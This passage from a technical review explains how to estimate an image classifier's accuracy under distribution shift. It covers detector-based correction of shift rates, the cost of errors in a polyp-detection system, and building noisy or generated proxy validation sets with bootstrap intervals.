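flagged share = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p turns the right-hand side into (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × p. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if nothing were shifted. The denominator is how much the flagged share rises as p goes from 0 to 1.

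With a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.8 and 41% of inputs flagged, the estimated shift rate is p = (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30. The estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.73. Using the flagged share instead of p would give 0.59 × 0.91 + 0.41 × 0.31 = 0.66.

The formula becomes unstable as TPR + TNR approaches 1. At exactly 1, the detector does no better than random guessing, the flagged share is the same at every shift rate, and the formula divides by zero. Just above 1, it magnifies chance fluctuations in the flagged share. For n independent verdicts and a flagged share f, the standard error of p is

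√(f(1 − f)/n) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, 200 verdicts give a standard error of 0.035/0.70, or about 0.05. With a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.55, the standard error would be 0.24, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 4,400 verdicts.

This calculation treats the TPR and TNR as exact, although they are also estimated from samples. If they are estimated from 100 shifted and 100 in-distribution images, the standard error in the example rises from 0.05 to about 0.065. Most of the increase comes from the TNR, because most of the inputs are in-distribution.

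The formula can also return impossible values, such as p = −0.07 when the detector flags only 15% of inputs. Replacing negative values with zero is reasonable for a single estimate, but it makes the estimates too high on average when the true rate is close to zero. A value well below zero suggests that the detector now raises fewer false alarms than it did in testing.

More verdicts don't help if the TPR or TNR differs between testing and deployment. Suppose that the detector catches only 60% of shifted inputs in deployment, not 90%. It then flags 32% of all inputs, and the formula gives a shift rate of 0.17 instead of 0.30. The weaker detector therefore raises the classifier's estimated accuracy to 0.81. A change in the TNR matters most when few or no inputs are shifted. If false alarms rise from 20% to 30% of ordinary inputs, the formula gives a shift rate of 14% even when the true rate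 is zero.

### Choosing the window of verdicts

The shift rate can change from week to week, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compute it from a sliding window of recent verdicts. Each new verdict replaces the oldest one in the window, and the method recalculates p. They correct each window without using evidence from earlier ones, which makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier.

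A long window gives a more precise estimate of an average over a longer period. For the worked example:

| Verdicts in the window | Standard error of p | 95% margin on the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | ±0.12 |
| 200 | 0.05 | ±0.06 |
| 800 | 0.025 | ±0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | ±0.01 |

These margins cover only chance variation in the verdicts. They are also valid only if the verdicts are independent, so repeated frames of the same animal make them too narrow.

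A long window delays the response to a change in the shift rate. If the rate jumps from 0 to 0.30, a window of 200 verdicts will give an estimate of only about 0.075 after 50 new inputs. The delay depends on traffic. A service that handles 1,000 images a day replaces 200 verdicts in about five hours, while a group of cameras that takes 20 images a day needs ten days.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues leave the window length to be tuned for each application. They advise a short window where the system must stop as soon as risk passes a limit, and a long one for judging whether the system is worth using over the long term. A user could run both on the same verdicts. They also mention giving recent verdicts more weight, for instance with exponentially decaying weights, but leave this for future work. Until the first window is full, the estimate relies on an initial guess at the shift rate, which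 they recommend getting from a pilot study.

### Where the error comes from

An estimate can be wrong because the frequencies are wrong or because the conditional accuracies are wrong. To separate the two, imagine combining the true shift rate with the measured accuracies. Going from the actual estimate to this intermediate figure changes only the rate, and going from there to the true accuracy changes only the conditional accuracies. The total error is therefore exactly

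rate error × (measured shifted accuracy − measured in-distribution accuracy)
+ p × error in shifted accuracy
+ (1 − p) × error in in-distribution accuracy

where p is the true shift rate and each error is the estimate minus the true value. With any number of conditions, true frequencies qₖ, true accuracies aₖ and estimates q̂ₖ and âₖ, the error is

Σₖ (q̂ₖ − qₖ) × âₖ + Σₖ qₖ × (âₖ − aₖ)

Suppose the estimated shift rate of 0.30 is right, but the true accuracy on the shifted inputs is 0.50 instead of the estimated 0.31. The overall accuracy estimate is then 0.73, which is below the true accuracy of 0.79 by 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06. If the rate estimate were also 0.05 too high, the error would grow by 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. If it were 0.05 too low, the error would shrink by about half.

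The split also helps in deciding which quantity to estimate more carefully. In this example, an error of 0.10 in the shift rate affects the estimate as much as an error of 0.20 in the shifted accuracy. At a shift rate of 5%, an error of 0.19 in the shifted accuracy would put the estimate off by only about 0.01. At 80%, the same error would put it off by 0.15, which a better detector would not reduce.

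### What the experiments found

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets, each drawn from several sources. For each, they trained a network on part of the data and used images from other sources as the shifted data. For NICO++, Office-31 and Office-Home, the training images came from a single source.

| Dataset | Task | Difference between sources | In-distribution test accuracy | Accuracy on the shifted sets |
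|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | 15 classes, camera-trap images | Camera | 0.91 | 0.31, 0.31 |
| NICO++ | 60 classes | Setting, such as grass or water | 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| Office-31 | 31 classes | Type of camera | 0.39 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Office-Home | 65 classes | Style of image | 0.40 | Clip art 0.11, art 0.13, product photographs 0.30 |
| Polyps | Outlining growths in images of the colon | Hospital and equipment | 0.87 | CVC-ClinicDB 0.71, EndoCV2020 0.74, Etis-LaribDB 0.33 |

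For the polyps, a prediction counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.5. IoU is the area the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover.

The researchers compared six detectors. The next table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and TNR, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it measures | CCT | NICO++ | Office-31 | Office-Home | Polyps |
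|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Highest class probability | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | – |
| Entropy | Spread of the class probabilities | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Energy | A combined score from all the logits | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GradNorm | Sensitivity of the entropy to the network's weights | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| kNN | Distance to the nearest training image inside the network | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
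| Typicality | Likelihood under a separate model of the images | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

No detector was good on all five datasets. Typicality, for example, was the best of the six on Office-31 but close to chance on the other four. The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it is 0.78 for the best detector on CCT and 0.22 for the best on Office-Home. With 200 verdicts, the standard error of the estimated shift rate would be about 0.05 on CCT and 0.16 on Office-Home.

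The researchers estimated accuracy with the detector that performed best on each dataset. They could pick it because they knew which images were shifted. A practitioner without this information may well choose a worse one.

To imitate deployment, they built streams of batches containing 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 images. Each batch was either entirely in-distribution or entirely shifted, and they varied the probability of a shifted batch from 0 to 1. A batch of several images counted as correct if its accuracy reached the 1st percentile of batch accuracies on the in-distribution validation data. For these larger batches, the method therefore estimates the share that pass this test rather than image-level accuracy.

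They also simulated detectors with chosen error rates. When balanced accuracy exceeded about 0.75, the error in the shift rate was usually below 0.1. The final accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. An error of 0.1 would be modest on CCT but large on Office-31, where accuracy ranges only from about 0.05 to 0.4.

The only baseline was the in-distribution validation accuracy, used as the accuracy estimate for every stream. At high shift rates, the event tree's error was often at least ten times smaller than the baseline's. At low rates, it was usually no better, because most inputs resembled the validation data. The experiments show that accounting for shift is better than ignoring it, but not how the event tree compares with other ways of estimating accuracy without labels.

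The baseline also did well on the product photographs in Office-Home, where the network's accuracy was 0.30, compared with 0.39 in validation. If every input were a product photograph, the baseline would be off by 0.09, while an event tree that took its shifted accuracy from the art images would be off by 0.17. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model.

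Larger batches generally improved the detectors but did not always improve the accuracy estimates. Estimation errors shrank on CCT and NICO++, stayed about the same on Office-31 and the polyp data, and grew on Office-Home. When the researchers mixed shifted and in-distribution images within batches, single images gave better estimates than nearly all the larger batches. Batching is therefore better suited to video, where neighbouring frames come from the same conditions, than to a web service that receives unrelated images from many users.

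Detector quality also carried over unevenly from one shifted set to another. The estimated TPR was accurate on CCT and NICO++, but far off on Office-31 for single images and on Office-Home at every batch size. The errors on the polyp data were moderate and shrank with larger batches. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge research showing that detectors may not generalise across types and severities of shift, but say they did not observe this on their benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with their Office-Home results.

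### From accuracy to cost

An event tree can also estimate the expected cost per case, which is the sum of each path's cost multiplied by its probability. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues calculated this for the polyp system, using illustrative prices based largely on American medical costs.

| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The system finds the polyp | $635 |
| The detector calls in a clinician, and the system would have been wrong | $1,905 |
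| The detector calls in a clinician, and the system would have been right | $1,955 |
| The system misses the polyp | $6,735 |

The endoscopy costs $635 per patient. A missed polyp adds a lifetime cost of $6,100. Calling in a clinician adds $1,320 to account for the chance that the clinician also misses the polyp. This amount falls by $50 if the system would have failed, because the image is then worth adding to the training data.

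The researchers set the system's maximum acceptable cost at $1,925, the cost of always calling in a clinician. Without a detector, the expected cost is $6,735 − $6,100 × accuracy, so the system has to be right at least 79% of the time to stay within that limit. In the simulations, the cost without a detector rose above the limit at a shift rate of about 0.4. With a detector that called in a clinician whenever it flagged an input, the cost stayed below the limit up to a rate of about 0.9.

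A polyp system with the probabilities in the worked detector tree would cost $2,282 per patient without the detector's alerts and $1,447 with them. The alerts save money because they send most of the likely failures to a clinician, which costs less than a third as much as missing a polyp.

The estimated costs were close to the true ones for the system with alerts. For the system without alerts, the estimates were much too low at high shift rates, so a user who relied on them could keep the system running after it had become more expensive than having no system.

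Developers can also use the same tree to help decide what to improve first, by changing one probability slightly and recalculating the cost. In the polyp study, improving the detector saved more than improving the classifier by the same amount. This result depends on the prices and the shift rate. The two improvements may also not be independent, since a better classifier can make shifted inputs easier to detect.

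This kind of event tree covers one type of event. A user could build another for a different danger, such as deliberate attacks, but adding up the results would assume the dangers are independent. Dependencies between dangers can be represented with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built such a network for a simulated line of self-driving vehicles that follow a leader and read traffic signs.

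Their detector, SafeML, measures how far the colour values of an incoming image are from those of the training images, and flags the image if the difference is statistically significant in any of the three colour channels. The network combines this result with the predicted sign, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. It then selects one of six states, from normal operation to a fallback mode for unreliable image recognition. This output assesses the safety of the whole system but does not estimate the classifier's accuracy.

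### Why one shifted accuracy is not enough

The base tree assumes that the classifier is about equally accurate on all shifted data. This holds for NICO++, where accuracy was between 0.24 and 0.27 on all five shifted sets, but not for the polyps, where accuracies were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.33. Because the highest and lowest polyp accuracies differ by 0.41, any single estimate is off by at least 0.20 for one of those two sets. For Office-Home, any single estimate is off by at least about 0.10 for some set.

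The error in the final estimate grows in proportion to the shift rate. For a polyp system with 30% shifted images, the estimate is 0.71 if they resemble Etis-LaribDB and 0.83 if they resemble EndoCV2020. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting an estimate based on an average, which may not match any of the hospitals. A larger window of verdicts doesn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which kind of shift is present.

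Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs that the training data covered poorly from inputs outside the conditions the system was designed for. For a car built for Europe, a rare European traffic sign is poorly covered, and a Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions. The classifier may recognise some of the rare signs, but its accuracy is zero on any Chinese sign that has no counterpart in its list of classes. The average accuracy over both kinds of input therefore depends on how often each occurs.

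Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose replacing the single shifted branch with several grades of expected accuracy or loss. Loss, the number that training tries to minimise, is higher for worse predictions. If 70% of polyp images are in-distribution with accuracy 0.87, 20% have a mild shift with accuracy 0.74, and 10% have a severe shift with accuracy 0.33, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.79. The detector must then distinguish the grades, and correcting its count requires knowing how often it mistakes each grade for each of the others. A system of linear equations, one for each grade, replaces the Rogan–Gladen formula. They leave testing this to future work.

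The same group had already dropped the grades altogether. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector's score should be used to predict the size of the loss instead of to give a yes-or-no verdict. A verdict needs a threshold, and they found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift was not necessarily the best for another. The scores were often fairly strongly related to the loss.

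They therefore altered training images artificially, fitted a generalised linear model (an extension of linear regression) to predict the loss from the detector scores, and tested it on real shifts in several datasets. On a polyp benchmark, the predicted loss was off by 5% on average, which corresponds to an error of 0.03 in IoU. Averaging such predictions over the deployment data would estimate average performance without a shift rate or a shifted branch. The authors describe the work as a feasibility study. Even an accurate average IoU doesn't determine the accuracy that the event tree estimates, which is the share of images that pass the IoU threshold of 0.5.

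All the accuracy estimates in the event-tree experiments used real shifted data for calibration. The paper suggests using added noise where such data are missing, but does not test this in the main experiments or in the appendix on batch size and mixed batches. The typical error of 0.01 to 0.1 may therefore not hold for a tree that uses noisy images instead.

Such a tree would take two figures from the noisy images: the accuracy on shifted data and the detector's TPR. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, an earlier paper from the same group (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues), also recommends checking detectors on artificially altered data. Strong noise may be easier to detect than a real shift and also harder to classify, which would push the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that noisy images give a TPR of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.31, while the true figures for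 the real shift are 0.6 and 0.50. With 30% of inputs shifted and a TNR of 0.8, the tree gives an estimated overall accuracy of 0.81, and the true value is 0.79. The two are close because the errors happen to nearly cancel. The estimate would be 0.05 too high if only the TPR were wrong, and 0.06 too low if only the accuracy were wrong.

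## Making shifted validation sets with noise

When no labelled shifted data exist, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest adding noise of several strengths to labelled images, but they give neither a formula nor the strengths. The general recipe is short. Take n labelled validation examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), apply an alteration c of severity s to each input, and keep the label. Then

accuracy at severity s = (1/n) Σ [f(cₛ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

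where f is the classifier and the bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Repeating this at several severities gives a ladder of accuracies. The difficult part is choosing the alteration and its severity.

### Recipes for images, text and tables

For Gaussian noise, scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. For every pixel and colour channel, draw a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute

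x′ = clip(x + σε, 0, 1)

Clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The noise level σ sets the severity. YAMLE, a software library with code adapted from the ImageNet-C benchmark, uses σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for images more than 64 pixels wide, and values from 0.04 to 0.10 for images up to 32 pixels wide. The strongest noise for small images is weaker than the second level for large ones, so a severity level doesn't specify the amount of noise unless σ is also given.

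Clipping also reduces contrast. White pixels can't get brighter, so noise only darkens them, and at σ = 0.38 a white area has an average value of about 0.85. Clipping is reasonable for a camera, whose sensor also has a maximum. *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence* (Qadeer, Chau and colleagues, 2021) instead raised the variance σ² in equal steps and rescaled each noisy image to its original mean and variance. This keeps overall brightness and contrast constant but weakens the original picture. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the picture's pixel values and 0.38 for the noise, the picture keeps 0.25/√(0.25² + 0.38²) = 55% of its contrast.

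Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces σ from 0.38 to about 0.10. Sensor noise arises before any resizing, so adding the noise at full resolution makes a proxy set more realistic.

Blending moves every pixel towards a constant c:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αc

Qadeer and colleagues set the constant c close to the image's mean and raised α from 0 to 1, at which point the image is uniform. The "contrast" corruption in YAMLE's code uses the same formula, with the image's mean colour as c and, for larger images, α between 0.6 and 0.95. It washes out the picture without adding texture.

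For text, Qadeer and colleagues replaced each word with a random word from the model's vocabulary with probability p and raised p from 0 to 1 in equal steps. At p = 0.1, a 20-word review loses two words on average. If its sentiment depends on the single word "not", replacement removes that word in a tenth of the copies and makes the original label wrong.

Tables need errors that their data pipeline could plausibly produce. In each case, the severity is the share q of records affected.

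- **Missing values.** Delete the entry in a column with probability q, and fill the gap in the same way as the live system.
- **Swapped values.** Choose a share q of the rows and shuffle their entries in one column. The column keeps its overall distribution but loses its relation to the other columns in those rows. Exchanging two columns, such as height and weight, imitates a different mistake.
- **Rescaled values.** Multiply an entry by a constant with probability q. Multiplying heights in centimetres by 0.394 imitates a clinic that recorded them in inches.

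The labels stay correct as long as only the records have changed, not the patients.

### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and random mixtures

Practitioners can use existing corruptions with set severity levels instead of devising their own. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to the ImageNet validation photographs. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of each photograph. They also supplied four extra types of corruption so that researchers could tune without using the test types.

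| Family | Main types | Extra type | Real causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle | Low light, random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur | Poor focus, frosted windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter | Snowfall, ice on the lens, daylight, rain or mud |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation | Lighting, enlargement, compression, photo editing |

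With the extra corruption types, there are 19 × 5 = 95 sets. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. TensorFlow offers a version of ImageNet-C with fixed randomness, so different teams can generate identical images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these suites to compare classifiers, so their scores need care when used to estimate accuracy. Some types are harder than others at the same severity number. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The benchmark adjusts for this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, but an accuracy estimate needs the raw accuracies.

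The five levels do not always change an image in the same direction either. In YAMLE's code for larger images, the first two levels of "saturation" reduce the colour to 30% and 10% of its original strength, while the other three intensify it. Accuracy could therefore rise between levels 2 and 3.

Real images often have several defects at once. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) created 200 random sets for CIFAR-10, each combining three corruptions at random strength. They drew these from ten types, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring effects, that look different from those in ImageNet-C. To imitate a particular camera, a practitioner should apply corruptions in the order they physically occur, for example fog, lens blur, sensor noise and then compression, because blurring an image after adding noise would smooth much of the noise away.

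### Choosing corruptions, severities and images

It is sensible to start by listing the faults that the equipment can produce. In a camera trap, a weak flash can cause shot noise and darkening, and a slow radio link can require compression. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) used only pixelation to recalibrate classifiers and found that other corruptions worked about equally well. That result concerns calibration error, though, and accuracy can depend heavily on the type of distortion. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested a large network that scored 99.8% on ordinary photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. Its score fell to 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern changed the brightness of the image, and to 24.6% when stickers covered parts of it.

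A proxy set for an unknown shift should leave out the corruptions used in training. Otherwise, it measures performance on familiar inputs. Salvador and colleagues excluded brightness, contrast and saturation from their tests because their networks had trained on images with random changes in all three. Noise needs the same check, since *A simple way to make neural networks robust* describes training with added noise as a strong baseline on ImageNet-C. The rule does not apply to a known fault. If the deployment camera produces blur and the network trained on similar blur, high accuracy on blurred images is a real advantage and belongs in the estimate.

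For networks trained on huge collections of web images, it is hard to find a corruption that was not in the training data. Li and colleagues easily found web images resembling those in ImageNet-C, and argue that most of its corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such networks. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics, bent vertical lines and overlapping shapes. These are useful for testing a network on unfamiliar corruptions, but few deployed cameras produce anything like them. A practitioner may have to choose between a realistic corruption that was in the training data and an unrealistic one that was not.

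The number of severities matters less than their range. Salvador and colleagues used the clean images and five levels of pixelation, while Qadeer and colleagues used 40 to 80 levels of noise. Li and colleagues set their strongest level so that either people or a standard network did no better than guessing, and spaced the others so that accuracy declined gradually. Five levels are enough to start with, and more can be added where accuracy drops sharply.

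The original images must come from outside the training set. In the Office-Home experiment by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the network scored 0.98 on its training images and 0.39 on validation images from the same source. A series of increasingly noisy sets made from the training images would have started at far too high a score. Images used to choose severities or tune a detector should also stay out of the final measurement.

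### Checking the labels

Strong corruption can make an object unrecognisable. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who saw distorted LAION-C images for 2.5 seconds each and chose among the 16 classes. On three of the six distortions, the best network did far better than the best person, so an image that people cannot identify may still contain enough information for a classifier.

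Li and colleagues therefore also trained a network on the distortions to find out how much usable information remained. This training raised accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers. Most of the images that the original network misclassified therefore still contained enough information to classify them correctly. The network trained on distortions serves only as a check, because its accuracy does not describe the classifier in use.

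Most projects can run a smaller version of the human check, in which someone who has not seen the labels classifies about 100 altered images from each severity, mixed with some clean ones. If this person agrees with the labels much less often at one severity than on the clean images, the disagreements are worth inspecting. Agreement on 95 of 100 images gives a 95% Wilson interval of 89% to 98%, so the check will detect a severe problem but not a small one.

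A noise severity that makes images unrecognisable should be dropped unless the deployed camera produces such images, in which case the classifier's mistakes on them count.

### Why noisy copies are not independent

Making more noisy copies increases the number of images, but not the number of animals, patients or scenes. Qadeer and colleagues stacked 40 to 80 noisy copies of each test set, which turns CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images into 400,000 to 800,000. LAION-C has more than 130,000 images made from 4,368 originals. If a classifier fails on one noisy copy of a half-hidden fox, it will probably fail on the next copy too.

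Suppose there are n originals with m copies each at the same severity, and the correlation between the results for two copies of the same original is ρ. The copies are then worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With 200 originals, ten copies of each and ρ = 0.6, the 2,000 copies are worth about 310 independent images. At an accuracy of 0.79, treating the copies as independent gives a margin of ±1.8 points, while the correct margin is ±4.5. One copy of each original would give ±5.6. Further copies help very little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 200/0.6, or about 330, independent images.

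In practice, there is no need to estimate ρ. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much a result varies, gives a valid interval if it resamples all copies of an example together.

1. For each original image, record whether the classifier was right on the clean version and on every altered copy.
2. Draw n originals at random with replacement, and include all the copies of each one drawn.
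3. Recalculate the accuracy at every severity and the overall estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

If the originals come in groups, such as bursts from one camera, it is better to resample whole groups than individual originals. *Fast and Useful* (2026), a paper on training classifiers with generated images, similarly calculates its intervals by resampling whole classes.

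Using the same original images at every severity has the advantage of making comparisons between severities more precise. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 0.92 to 0.88 because noise makes 50 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct. The margin of error on this 4-point drop is ±1.5 points, but it would be ±2.6 points if each severity used separate images.

### How severity decides the estimate

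Suppose a classifier has the following accuracies, and 30% of the deployment data is shifted. The last column is 0.7 × 0.92 plus 0.3 × the accuracy at each severity.

| Severity | Accuracy | Overall accuracy at a shift rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The estimate ranges from 0.91 to 0.72, depending on which severity represents the shifted data. With 1,000 originals, chance variation would add at most about ±0.02, so an interval that reflected only chance variation would be misleadingly narrow. The range widens from about 0.03 at a shift rate of 0.05 to 0.51 at a rate of 0.8.

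Averaging the four severities gives a shifted accuracy of 0.615 and an overall estimate of 0.83, but this assumes all four are equally common in deployment. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world. A benchmark can weight the levels equally to make comparisons fair, but an estimate for a particular deployment needs the actual frequencies. Unlabelled deployment data can help choose the severity.

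Without such data, engineers can still use the ladder to help make a decision. If the system needs an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, its accuracy on shifted inputs must be at least (0.80 − 0.644)/0.3 = 0.52, which is slightly below the accuracy at severity 3. Engineers can look at the severity 3 images and judge whether the worst expected conditions would be harder for the classifier than these images.

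### The detector's assumed true positive rate

Without real shifted data, the OOD detector's true positive rate (TPR) is also measured on the noisy images, so the chosen severity affects the estimated shift rate as well. Suppose the detector flags 25% of the deployment data and has a true negative rate of 0.9. Correcting for its errors gives the following estimates.

| Severity of the proxy set | TPR on that set | Estimated shift rate | Estimated overall accuracy |
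|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The range is narrower than before because the effects on accuracy and shift rate partly cancel, but this is reassuring only if real shifted inputs resemble one of the severities in both respects. A new background, for instance, might be as hard to detect as severity 1 but lower accuracy as much as severity 4. The true shift rate would then be 0.75 and the true accuracy 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.41, about half the lowest estimate in the table.

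Tuning the detector on the noisy images can make this worse, because a threshold that separates clean images from severely noisy ones may miss milder or different shifts. Measuring the TPR on the same images used for tuning also tends to overestimate it. Using different original images for tuning and measurement removes that bias, but it does not make the noise more realistic.

### Generated images instead of noise

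Noise can only degrade existing images, whereas an image generator can produce new objects, poses and backgrounds, and the text prompt supplies the label. *GenSyn10* (2026) provides 60,000 such images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 20,000 from each of three generators. Its tests on shifted data use a generator held out from training. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 images scored up to 96.86% on the generated ones, so the shift was mild for the best of them. Anyone using these images as a proxy set could easily underestimate how much a more severe shift would reduce accuracy.

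Generators can also learn from unlabelled deployment data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes work by Ktena and colleagues on medical diagnosis. They trained generators on images that included unlabelled samples from the deployment setting, then generated extra examples of groups that were rare in the labelled data. They wanted to improve diagnostic models, but the same approach could produce a proxy set that looks like a new hospital's images, which random noise cannot do. The paper warns that the generated data may also introduce biases.

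*Fast and Useful* indirectly supports that warning. A network trained on real photographs in 100 ImageNet classes scored 77.1% on real validation images, while the same type of network trained only on images from the generator FLUX.2-klein scored 17.1%. The generated images were therefore a poor substitute for real photographs as training data. Measuring their value as a proxy set directly would mean training a classifier on real images and testing it on generated ones.

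The accuracy of the network trained on real photographs varied widely across real shifted datasets. The network scored 66.1% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 30.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. It scored 21.1% on sketches and 4.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. A generated set that resembles one of these shifts might still give a very poor estimate of accuracy on the others.

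Generated labels need checking too, because a generator may produce an image of a dog from a prompt for a fox. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the classifier's true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy will be about 85.5%, assuming the classifier rarely makes the same mistake as the generator. Images from the same prompt may also be very similar, in which case the bootstrap should resample prompts instead of single images.

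## Using synthetic sets to predict accuracy on unlabelled data

The severity of a proxy set can determine the accuracy estimate, and unlabelled deployment data can help to choose that severity. One approach is to find the proxy set that most resembles the deployment data and use the network's accuracy on that set as the estimate. Another is to measure accuracy on many proxy sets, fit a curve relating accuracy to a statistic that needs no labels, and use the curve to estimate accuracy from the deployment data's value of that statistic.

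Mean confidence is the simplest such statistic. Suppose the classifier from the severity ladder has these mean confidences:

| Severity | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The network's mean confidence on the deployment data is 0.75. The nearest set is severity 3, so the estimated accuracy is 0.55. Interpolating between severities 2 and 3 instead gives 0.55 + (0.05/0.14) × 0.24 = 0.64.

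Interpolation is usually the better choice when the severities are this far apart, because a small change in confidence can make the nearest-set estimate jump. If the deployment confidence rose from 0.76 to 0.78, the nearest set would change from severity 3 to severity 2, and the estimate would go from 0.55 to 0.79. The interpolated estimate would go from 0.65 to 0.69. Adding severities between 2 and 3 would make the jump smaller.

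Both approaches assume that datasets with equal output statistics have equal accuracy. This means the same function g must satisfy a(D) = g(s(D)) for the proxy sets and the deployment data, where s(D) is the output statistic of a dataset D and a(D) is the classifier's accuracy on it. The labelled proxy sets can be used to test whether g is the same for different corruptions, but not whether it holds for the deployment data. The assumption fails, for example, if the classifier is confidently wrong about animals in front of an unfamiliar background.

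### Matching the most similar set

Salvador and colleagues developed a matching method to recalibrate a classifier's confidence on shifted data.

1. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on, and make six sets from them: the clean images and five levels of pixelation.
2. Record the network's mean confidence on each set, and fit a separate temperature to each.
3. Compute the mean confidence on the unlabelled deployment images.
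4. Select the set whose mean confidence is nearest.
5. Apply that set's temperature to the deployment images.

The first two steps only need to be done once, so a new batch of deployment data requires little more than averaging its confidences. Salvador and colleagues also tried comparing the whole distribution of confidences instead of the mean, using two standard distances, and found no significant difference.

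A simpler variant fits a single temperature to all six sets pooled together. It needs no deployment data, but the temperature is a compromise between sets that need different corrections. On the ladder above, average confidence exceeds average accuracy by 0.12 across the five sets, but by 0.03 on clean images. A temperature that corrects the larger gap makes the classifier underconfident on clean images. In the tests on artificial corruptions, compared with ordinary temperature scaling, pooling improved calibration at high severities but worsened it at low ones. Matching improved it at high severities without worsening it at low ones.

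The results on other shifts were mixed. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

| Shifted data | No correction | Ordinary temperature scaling | Nearest set | Pooled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (the version closest to the original) | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Office-Home, mean of 12 pairs of sources | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
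| VisDA-2017, mean of 6 networks | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Matching helped most on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black and white drawings. Pixelation looks nothing like a drawing, so a proxy set can be useful without resembling the deployment images. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild, matching was hardly better than ordinary temperature scaling.

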